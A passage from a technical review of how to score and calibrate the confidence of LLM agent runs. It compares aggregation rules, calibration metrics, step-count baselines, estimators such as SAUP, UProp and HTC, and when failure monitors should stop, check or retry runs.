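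Letting the agent see its earlier confidences helped the minimum more than the other rules. The minimum's AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.81 on ALFWorld and from 0.61 to 0.73 on WebShop, although the last step's confidence still ranked first. When the agent reconsiders a low-confidence action, its new score replaces the original. Zhang and colleagues found that reconsidering often raised confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones. They give the example of an agent that invents a plausible explanation and becomes sure of a wrong plan. The replaced scores then no longer show some of the doubt that the minimum is supposed to detect.

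*GRUET* finds the opposite for the last step. It samples up to 14 further versions of the agent's reasoning at each turn, builds a graph of the steps they share and the points where they diverge, and treats more branches as more uncertainty. Averaging over all turns had the highest AUROC in seven of the ten combinations of model family and benchmark, and averaging over only the most uncertain quarter of turns was best in the other three. Using the last turn alone was 13 points worse than averaging over all turns.

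Averaging over all turns also requires many more samples. A SWE-bench run has around 40 turns, so taking 14 extra samples per turn means about 560 in total, compared with 14 for the first turn alone. Averaging only the most uncertain quarter of turns requires just as many, because the program has to score every turn to find them.

The paper recommends the first turn as an alternative that takes less computation and performs comparably, but its results support this better for short runs. On the InterCode sets, which allow at most ten turns, the first turn's AUROC averaged 7 points below that of all turns. On SWE-bench the gap was 16 points, and for the Qwen3.5 models on SWE-bench Lite the first turn was no better than guessing. This may be because SWE-bench runs are longer, so one turn is a smaller part of each. But the study also used larger models on SWE-bench, where the small ones solved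 nothing, so its results can't separate the effect of length from that of the model.

Bouchard and Chauhan found no rule that worked everywhere. The table shows the AUROC of the normalised token probabilities, averaged over the five models using the published results. The last column uses only the number of agent turns, with fewer turns counted as a better sign.

| Dataset | First | Last | Mean | Minimum | Number of turns |
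|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-v4 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.61 | – |
| Airline | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Telecom | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Retail | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The mean is the best of the four rules on BFCL-v4 and the worst on the airline tasks, where failed runs tended to have higher token probabilities than successful ones. Even with a single model, gpt-4o-mini, the minimum had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks but 0.24 on telecom tasks, where it usually scored failed runs above successful ones. A developer who chose the minimum based on retail data and then used it for telecom requests would have accepted many of the failed runs.

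Failed airline runs were longer than successful ones, which might explain why the mean is misleading there. For Qwen2.5-7B, failed runs averaged 20.9 turns and successful ones 12.9, and the mean's AUROC was only 0.17. An agent that keeps repeating itself produces text that is easy to predict, so long failures could have high average token probabilities. The study did not test this explanation.

Many of these figures are uncertain. The airline set has only 50 tasks, and gpt-4o-mini solved 12 of them. In the paper's main grid of three token-based scores and four rules, 91 of 240 results fall below 0.5, but only 21 have a 95% interval entirely below 0.5. Fifteen of those 21 are on telecom tasks, so noise alone does not explain the reversal there.

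Choosing a rule after seeing the results can also make it look better than it is. On the three customer-service sets, the best fixed combination of token-based score and rule had an average AUROC of 0.53. Picking the best combination separately for each model and dataset raises the average to 0.62, but a developer can't do that before knowing which runs succeeded. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried weighting turns by how far the conversation had moved from the original request, and by how far each result differed from the action. The best weighted version averaged only 0.43.

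### Run length and the word "product"

In Matsnev's study, the "product" ranked ALFWorld runs better than any other rule. The next table compares its AUROC for the plain agent with those of two scores that ignore the agent's confidence. One score is the product of random numbers, one for each step, and the other is 1 divided by the number of steps.

| Score | ALFWorld | WebShop | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
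| Product of stated confidences | 0.909 | 0.781 | 0.503 |
| Product of random numbers | 0.916 | 0.712 | 0.540 |
| 1 / number of steps | 0.957 | 0.735 | 0.529 |

On ALFWorld, the number of steps alone ranked runs better than the confidences did for all three agents Matsnev tested. A run stops as soon as the agent reaches the goal, while a failed run often continues to the step limit, so the final length is almost enough to tell whether a run succeeded, without any confidence score.

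On WebShop, the product of the step confidences predicted success better than run length did, with an AUROC 0.02 to 0.05 higher for the three agents. On REAL, run length did not help predict whether the plain agent would succeed. For the agent that kept its earlier confidences in view, longer runs were more likely to succeed, so predicting success from shorter length gave an AUROC of 0.375. A rule that penalises every extra step would therefore lower confidence in the runs that were more likely to succeed.

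This result is hard to reuse because the name "product" is ambiguous. Matsnev's printed formula is a geometric mean, but the reported figures fit a plain product, so a developer who used the formula would get different results. If every step has a confidence of 0.85, the plain product is 0.087 for a 15-step run and 0.0003 for a 50-step run, while the geometric mean is 0.85 for both.

### Why the last step succeeds in one study and fails in two

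The kind of score explains part of the conflict. An agent that states its confidence at the last step can consider the whole run, so its score can serve as a forecast of the run's outcome. A token probability or a measure of diverging reasoning at that step describes only the last action. Many runs end with a routine action, such as a closing message to a customer, which may be just as predictable after a failure as after a success.

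A successful ALFWorld run ends with the action that completes the task, while a failed run can stop in the middle of a search. In the bowl task, for example, the successful agent finished by using the lamp, while the failed agent was still examining the desk. The outcome was therefore already fairly clear by the time of the last score, so that score's high AUROC doesn't show that an agent can predict failure early enough for someone to intervene.

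Agents can also judge their own success better on some tasks than on others. In ALFWorld, an agent can see, for example, that a bowl is under the lamp. In τ²-bench's airline tasks, success depends mainly on whether the booking database ends up in exactly the right state, and an agent that misunderstood a rule may see no sign of its mistake. Bouchard and Chauhan asked models to judge whole runs up to the agent's final action and used the probability of the answer "true" as the score. This score's AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.85 on BFCL-v4, but between 0.23 and 0.66 on the airline tasks. Since even a score based on almost the whole run can fail, a good result for the last step on ALFWorld may not carry over to customer service.

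The two studies that use token probabilities got similar results for the mean. *GRUET* also tested perplexity, which ranks actions the same way as the geometric mean of token probabilities. Perplexity averaged over all turns had an AUROC of 0.48 across models and benchmarks. The corresponding average over Bouchard and Chauhan's 20 combinations is also 0.48, although their tasks and models were different. Averaged token probabilities seem to be a poor predictor of whether an agent succeeds.

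Results for stated confidence vary more. Mean stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.78 on ALFWorld and 0.76 on WebShop for the plain agent of Zhang and colleagues, but only 0.56 on the programming tasks in *GRUET*. *GRUET* used smaller open models, and Zhang and colleagues note that small models are worse at expressing uncertainty. Its programming runs also lasted up to 60 turns, and a mean over many routine turns can hide the few that mattered.

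In *GRUET*, changing the step score affected AUROC more than changing the rule for combining scores. With the rule fixed at the mean of all turns, the eleven scores had AUROCs from 0.46 to 0.75. With the paper's own score, the six rules had AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.76. No rule can recover information that the step scores don't contain, but the choice of rule can still be decisive for a particular task, as the telecom results show.

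A small experiment by Bouchard and Chauhan suggests the same. They went back to 647 decision points in gpt-4o-mini's airline runs, sampled five alternative next actions at each, and measured how often these used the same tool or reply type as the original. The mean agreement over a run had an AUROC of 0.59 and the minimum had 0.58. Only 12 runs were successful, which is too few to show which rule is better or whether either is better than chance.

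### Comparisons that are missing

The product has not had a fair test, because none of the four studies asked agents for survival factors. Zhang and colleagues asked for a confidence level after each action without saying what it should cover. Matsnev asked how likely the action was to make progress, which is closer to a survival factor, but an action can make progress and still contain an error that ruins the task later. Neither Bouchard and Chauhan nor *GRUET* multiplied scores across turns.

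Calibration has been studied less than ranking. *GRUET* reports only ranking measures, and Bouchard and Chauhan report the ECE of token probabilities only for the mean. The evidence that the minimum is better calibrated on agent runs therefore comes largely from the ALFWorld and WebShop results, where the agents were overconfident. The minimum would make calibration error worse for an underconfident agent.

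Zhang and colleagues also report no comparison with the number of steps, even though Matsnev's results on the same two benchmarks show how informative that number is about a run's outcome. It is therefore unclear how far the last step's AUROC of 0.91 on ALFWorld exceeds what the step count alone would achieve on the same runs. Comparing only runs of similar length, or leaving out those that reached the step limit, would answer this.

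The studies also score whole runs without labelling their steps, so they can't test whether the minimum finds the step that went wrong, which is its most natural use. The planner that Lin and colleagues used to label steps in ALFWorld could provide those labels. A researcher could then count how often the lowest confidence falls on the first wrong step and how often it falls on a harmless detour like the one in the bowl run.

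## Calibrating and testing a run confidence

Published comparisons disagree about which rule best predicts success, so developers have to test the rules on runs of their own agent. They can use the same runs to fit the correction that turns a score into a probability.

### From labelled runs to a fitted score

The developer first decides what counts as success, including for runs that stop without an answer. Lin and colleagues counted such runs as failures in a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles. If a language model assigns the labels, its mistakes limit the test's accuracy. Zhang, Xiong and Wu used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, and it agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample. If a judge mislabels 5% of runs, an agent that always succeeds will appear to succeed 95% of the time, so a developer who plans to accept runs with confidence above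 0.95 without review needs more accurate labels.

The runs should come from tasks like those the agent will face, and should be collected without a monitor that stops or corrects them. If a monitor stops the low-scoring runs, nobody learns how many of them would have succeeded.

All steps of a run share one outcome, so they should all go in either the fitting set or the test set. Otherwise a model can score well by recognising the run. Repeated runs of one task cause a similar problem, because the model can learn that the task is hard. Splitting by task avoids both problems. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) divided 198 tasks into 158 for training, 19 for validation and 21 for testing.

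The developer then computes the product, minimum, mean and last score for every run, and fits a simple map from each score to the success rate. One map for the product raises it to a power $b$:

$$\hat R = \Bigl(\prod_t c_t\Bigr)^{b}$$

If an agent reports 0.97 for steps with a survival factor of 0.95, the right power is $\ln 0.95/\ln 0.97 = 1.68$. The same power corrects a ten-step product from 0.74 to 0.60 and a forty-step product from 0.30 to 0.13. The fitted power may be below 1 for an agent that repairs many of its errors.

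Platt scaling and isotonic regression work with any combining rule. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down as the score rises. Temperature scaling divides a score's log-odds by a fitted number. It can pull an overconfident 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below 0.5, so it is unsuitable for an agent that usually fails. This may be why, in Zhang, Xiong and Wu's experiments, last-step token probabilities still had an ECE of 0.436 on Humanity's Last Exam after temperature scaling.

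A map can also combine several rules. Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on their chains of four unrelated questions, using the number of step confidences and their mean, minimum, maximum and product as inputs. On held-out chains, its ECE was 0.04 to 0.18, compared with 0.36 to 0.53 for the plain product. The regression does not model how errors are linked, so the improvement came from correcting overconfidence.

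Such maps need few labels. On HotpotQA, isotonic regression fitted to 25 labelled runs was better calibrated than the agent's raw forecasts in about three quarters of resamples, and with 200 runs it was better calibrated in almost all of them. More labels did not improve the ranking of runs. A developer should therefore compare the fitted rules by both Brier score and AUROC on the held-out tasks, and keep a separate, unused set to measure the chosen rule.

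### Forecasts made during a run

A monitor that can interrupt a run needs a forecast before the end. Lin and colleagues propose *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error* (TC-ECE) for testing such forecasts. A checkpoint is a point in a run at which the scorer gives a forecast, and every checkpoint counts as one prediction of the run's final outcome:

$$\text{TC-ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|I_m|}{n}\,\Bigl|\frac{1}{|I_m|}\sum_{(j,t)\in I_m}\bigl(Y^{(j)} - \hat R(h_t^{(j)})\bigr)\Bigr|$$

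Here $I_m$ is the set of checkpoints whose forecasts fall in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of checkpoints, $\hat R(h_t^{(j)})$ is the forecast for run $j$ after step $t$, and $Y^{(j)}$ is that run's outcome. The test does not require labels for individual steps.

The formula pools early and late checkpoints, so their errors can cancel. Suppose a scorer forecasts 0.60 at step 1 of 100 runs, of which 80 succeed, and 0.60 at step 5 of another 100 runs, of which 40 succeed. Together, 120 of the 200 runs succeed, so the TC-ECE is 0, although the forecasts are off by 0.20 at both steps.

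This happened on HotpotQA, where Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions in at most six steps each and, at each step, output a probability that its final answer would be correct. The gap in the table is the average forecast minus the success rate of the runs that reached that step, calculated from unrounded values. The last column gives the gap after isotonic regression fitted to all checkpoints together.

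| Step | Runs | Average forecast | Success rate | Gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.49 | 0.66 | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.63 | 0.66 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.84 | 0.68 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.62 | 0.35 | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.56 | 0.28 | +0.28 | +0.32 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.13 | +0.32 | +0.41 |

The correction reduced TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, close to a perfect score of 0, but it left forecasts far too high at steps 4 to 6, which are the forecasts for the runs in trouble. Adding the step number as a second input to the map could correct this if there are enough late checkpoints.

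Forecasts were also too high late in the run in the other three tests by Lin and colleagues. On ALFWorld, the gap went from −0.12 in the first ten steps to +0.42 in the last ten for Qwen3.5-9B, and from +0.30 to +0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B. Throughout the run, the same agents' confidence in single steps was lower than the share of steps that didn't lengthen the route to the goal. A developer therefore can't work out how to correct an agent's step confidences just from knowing that it is overconfident about the task.

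Lin and colleagues recommend reporting the signed gap for each step or block of steps, along with the number of runs. The ECE of the worst step is harder to interpret because ECE tends to be too high in small samples. When they simulated a perfectly calibrated scorer with the same number of checkpoints, the worst step's ECE was typically 2.2 times the pooled value.

Uncertainty intervals should come from resampling whole runs and refitting the map each time. For the corrected HotpotQA forecasts, refitting widened the 95% interval for TC-ECE from 0.018–0.076 to 0.017–0.133.

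### Baselines that ignore the agent's confidence

Runs that are still going after many steps often fail, so a forecast based only on the current step number can be hard to beat. Lin and colleagues fitted such a forecast with logistic regression and compared it with the agent's stated forecast and with the product of the agent's step confidences so far.

| Test | Score | TC-ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
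|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | Stated forecast | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| | Product so far | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| | Step number | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | Stated forecast | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| | Product so far | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.732 |
| | Step number | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | Stated forecast | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
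| | Product so far | 0.093 | 0.109 | 0.662 |
| | Step number | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step number beat the stated forecast on every measure for both models. On HotpotQA, the stated forecast ranked runs slightly better but gave worse probabilities, and neither difference was clear after a correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs on the same HotpotQA questions averaged only 2.7 steps, so the step number ranked them no better than chance (AUROC 0.495). The stated forecast and the product ranked them clearly better, but their TC-ECE was more than 0.2 higher than the baseline's.

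The product did well on ALFWorld partly because it falls at every step, so it also reflects how many steps the run took. For Llama, the stated forecast was usually higher in runs that failed. Isotonic regression can't reverse that order, so it flattened the forecasts almost to a constant. Their TC-ECE fell below 0.001, but their Brier score of 0.098 only matched that of a constant forecast of 0.11.

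That constant is far below Llama's per-run success rate of 32%, because failed runs last longer and contribute more checkpoints. Lin and colleagues therefore also report a version of TC-ECE that gives every run equal weight.

A baseline for a live monitor may use the current step and the step limit but not the run's total length, which is unknown until the run ends. On HotpotQA, 77% of runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the limit of six, so total length helps predict the outcome. When the developer scores only finished runs, the baseline should include total length.

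Task difficulty can also make a score look better than it is. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of runs of easy tasks and 10% of runs of hard ones, with equal numbers of easy and hard runs. A scorer that only distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones has an AUROC of 0.90 over all runs. Among runs of one task it has an AUROC of 0.50, because it gives them all the same score.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, recommends reporting AUROC within each task as well as across all tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) also compares successes and failures of the same model on the same task. The overall AUROC is relevant to deciding whether to accept or review finished work, since a hard task is a good reason for review. The within-task AUROC matters more for deciding whether to retry, because a second attempt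 at an impossible task will also fail.

### How the data thin out

Few runs are still clean at late steps, so estimates of the hazard there are imprecise. Of 1,000 runs with a survival factor of 0.95 per step, about 129 are clean after 40 steps, and the estimated hazard at step 41 has a standard error of 0.019. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 3,700 runs. Pooling steps 41 to 50 requires fewer runs if the hazard is roughly constant across them. The original 1,000 runs contain about 1,030 of these steps with a clean prefix, which gives a standard error of 0.007.

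A forecast of the final outcome can use every run that reaches a step, clean or not, but these runs also become scarce at later steps. Only 15 HotpotQA runs reached step 6, so their 13% success rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. This is enough precision to show that an average forecast of 0.45 was too high, but not enough to fit a separate correction for that step.

Testing a high threshold also requires many labelled runs. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of accepted runs succeed, a developer has to see 59 accepted runs without a failure. If one run in ten scores above the threshold, that takes about 590 labelled runs, and more if any accepted run fails.

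### Estimators that replace a fixed rule

**SAUP**, short for Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation, gives critical steps more weight. Lin and colleagues write its score as

$$\hat U = \sum_t w_t\,u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the uncertainty of step $t$ and the weight $w_t$ depends on the agent's situation and history. In run A, with $u_t = 1 - c_t$ and equal weights that sum to 1, the score is 0.067. If step 4 counts five times as much as each other step, the score rises to 0.16. If step 4 is a harmless detour with a fifth of the usual weight, the score falls to 0.04.

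SAUP learns its weights by training a hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of unobserved states from observations. According to *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025), this training requires correct labels from the same kind of task as the test. SAUP produces a risk score, which still needs to be mapped to a probability.

**UProp** measures uncertainty that a decision inherits from earlier ones. Suppose an agent is equally likely to open report A or report B. After A it always answers 12, and after B it always answers 15. Sampling the answer repeatedly after the agent has opened A shows no uncertainty, although the answer depends on a coin toss one step earlier. For a task $x$ and decisions $y_1, \dots, y_t$, the total uncertainty of the latest decision is

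$$H(y_t \mid x) = H(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x) + I(y_t;\, y_{1:t-1} \mid x)$$

The entropy $H$ measures how spread out the possible decisions are. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains once the earlier decisions are fixed. The second term, the mutual information $I$, is the uncertainty inherited from those earlier decisions. In the example, the first term is 0 bits and the second is 1 bit.

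Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would require following every branch of every decision. UProp instead samples several alternatives at each step, continues from one of them, and repeats this for several complete runs. It then estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the alternatives at earlier steps differ from the one chosen. This can produce an overestimate, because two very different searches add to the inherited uncertainty even when both lead to the same next action.

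UProp computes its score without success labels, but it needs many extra samples and an environment where the agent can safely repeat the task. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested it on HotpotQA, StrategyQA and operating-system tasks. They report AUROC gains of 2.3% to 11% over single-answer methods whose step scores they combined into one score. UProp measures variety in the agent's decisions, which can be high when several good routes exist, so its score too needs calibrating before anyone can read it as a probability of failure.

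**Holistic Trajectory Calibration** (HTC) is the method of Zhang, Xiong and Wu. It summarises the token probabilities of a whole run in 48 numbers. These describe how confidence changes between steps, how unstable it is within a step, how the run starts and ends, and how many steps and tokens it contains. A logistic regression turns them into a probability:

$$\hat R = \sigma(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{48}x_{48} + b)$$

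where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. One version penalises non-zero weights, so that it keeps only the most useful features. The table compares this version with temperature-scaled token probabilities from the last step.

| Benchmark | ECE, last step | ECE, HTC | AUROC, last step | AUROC, HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.698 | 0.752 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0.139 | 0.102 | 0.610 | 0.706 |
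| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.436 | 0.031 | 0.628 | 0.644 |

The large drop in ECE on Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence for the 48 features, because a constant confidence equal to the success rate would also have an ECE near zero. The AUROC gains on SimpleQA and GPQA are better evidence, but the baselines do not include a model that uses only the number of steps, which is one of HTC's features.

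HTC requires token probabilities and a small set of labelled runs. In tests with 100 to 400 runs of SimpleQA, its errors were lower and more stable than those of neural networks and other flexible models. A version trained on several benchmarks also had the lowest ECE on GAIA, which was not in its training data.

**Bayesian networks** suit agents with fixed stages. Lin and colleagues describe one for a system that plans a search, evaluates what it finds and writes an answer. Each stage has a hidden variable for whether it went right, and links between the variables represent how errors spread. The evidence comes from the system's own evaluations and from disagreement between samples.

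For example, suppose a plan is right 90% of the time, and the final answer is right 95% of the time after a right plan and 10% of the time after a wrong one. The chance of success is 86.5%. If sampled plans disagree for 20% of right plans and 70% of wrong ones, disagreement lowers the chance that the plan is right to 72% and the chance of success to 71%. If the run then fails, there is an 88% chance that the plan was wrong, so the developer knows to check the plan first. However, someone has to record signals at every stage and estimate all these probabilities, which is impractical if the agent chooses its own sequence of steps.

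Lin and colleagues did not test any of these four estimators against the step-number baseline. Their recorded runs lacked the information that SAUP, UProp and the Bayesian network require, and testing HTC would have required rebuilding it.

### When to stop, check or ask

For finished work, the confidence threshold for skipping review depends on the costs of a failure and a review. If an undetected failure costs \$100 and a review that always catches and fixes it costs \$5, a review is worth its cost when the chance of failure is above 5%. The developer should then accept runs without review only when their confidence is above 0.95. If a review costs \$20, the threshold falls to 0.80.

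The effect of intervening during a run is less predictable, because the agent may react badly. Vasudev and colleagues trained a small critic model to predict failure from the steps so far, and it had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 0.6, the program either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's context, at most three times per run.

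On HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 solved 64% of the questions without the critic and at most 38.5% with it, a loss of about 26 percentage points. On GAIA it lost 30 points or more, though that test had only 30 tasks. Qwen-3-8B lost at least 2 points on HotpotQA, and GLM-4.7 at best matched its score without the critic.

Better timing would not have helped much. Qwen-3-8B succeeded in 57% of runs with no intervention, 51% when the critic chose when to intervene, and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random steps. No critic threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 raised the success rate above 57%. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded immediately. When an intervention undid a correct answer, the agent often treated that answer as wrong and tried something else.

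Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those that intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils. The success rate changes by

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

so intervention helps only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, $r$ was 12% and $d$ was 56%. The break-even failure rate was 82%, so Vasudev and colleagues predicted a gain. In the full test with 202 tasks, the best-supported gain was 2.8 points.

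A pilot of this size can detect a large loss but not a small gain. If intervention rescues five of 50 runs and spoils three, the net gain is 4 percentage points with a standard error of about 6. Some of those changes would also happen by chance if the agent ran twice without intervention. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* recommends comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts, so that a retry doesn't get credit for a second chance that any method could have had.

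Running a task a second time can improve results more than intervening in the first run. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that on HotpotQA, intervening only in runs that would fail would add 4 to 8 points, while running each task twice to completion and always choosing the better result would add 7 to 11. Both figures assume perfect predictions.

Stopping a run to save money depends less on how the agent reacts. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* describes a system, FailFast–RestartSmart, that restarts unpromising runs and uses 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens at a false-positive rate of 5%. Stopping without a restart makes sense when finishing the run would cost more than its expected value. A run with a 5% chance of producing work worth \$50 has an expected value of \$2.50, so it isn't worth spending another \$4 on computing.

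Asking the user helps when the request is ambiguous and the user knows what was meant, but it does little when the agent lacks a fact the user doesn't know either. The agent therefore needs separate estimates of what stopping, checking and asking would each achieve. Lin and colleagues use the term *intervention advantage* for the expected benefit of an action compared with continuing.

Risk alone can't determine that benefit. In an invented example, one agent may have edited the wrong file, and another may have emailed the wrong person. Each run has a 30% chance of failure, and a failure costs \$100. A human check costs \$10 and spoils 10% of sound runs. It can save 90% of the failing file runs, since the edit is easy to undo, but only 10% of the failing email runs. The last column shows the email run when the check comes before sending.

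| | File edited | Email sent | Email not yet sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Share of failures that a check prevents | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Expected loss prevented | \$27 | \$3 | \$27 |
| Expected loss from spoiling a sound run | \$7 | \$7 | \$7 |
| Cost of the check | \$10 | \$10 | \$10 |
| Net benefit | +\$10 | −\$14 | +\$10 |

With $k$ for the cost of the check and $L$ for the cost of a failure, a check pays when the chance of failure is above

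$$\frac{d + k/L}{r + d}$$

The threshold is 20% for the edited file and 100% for the sent email, so no run confidence is low enough to justify checking the email after it is sent. Before it is sent, the threshold is also 20%. A developer should therefore place the check just before an action that the agent can't undo.
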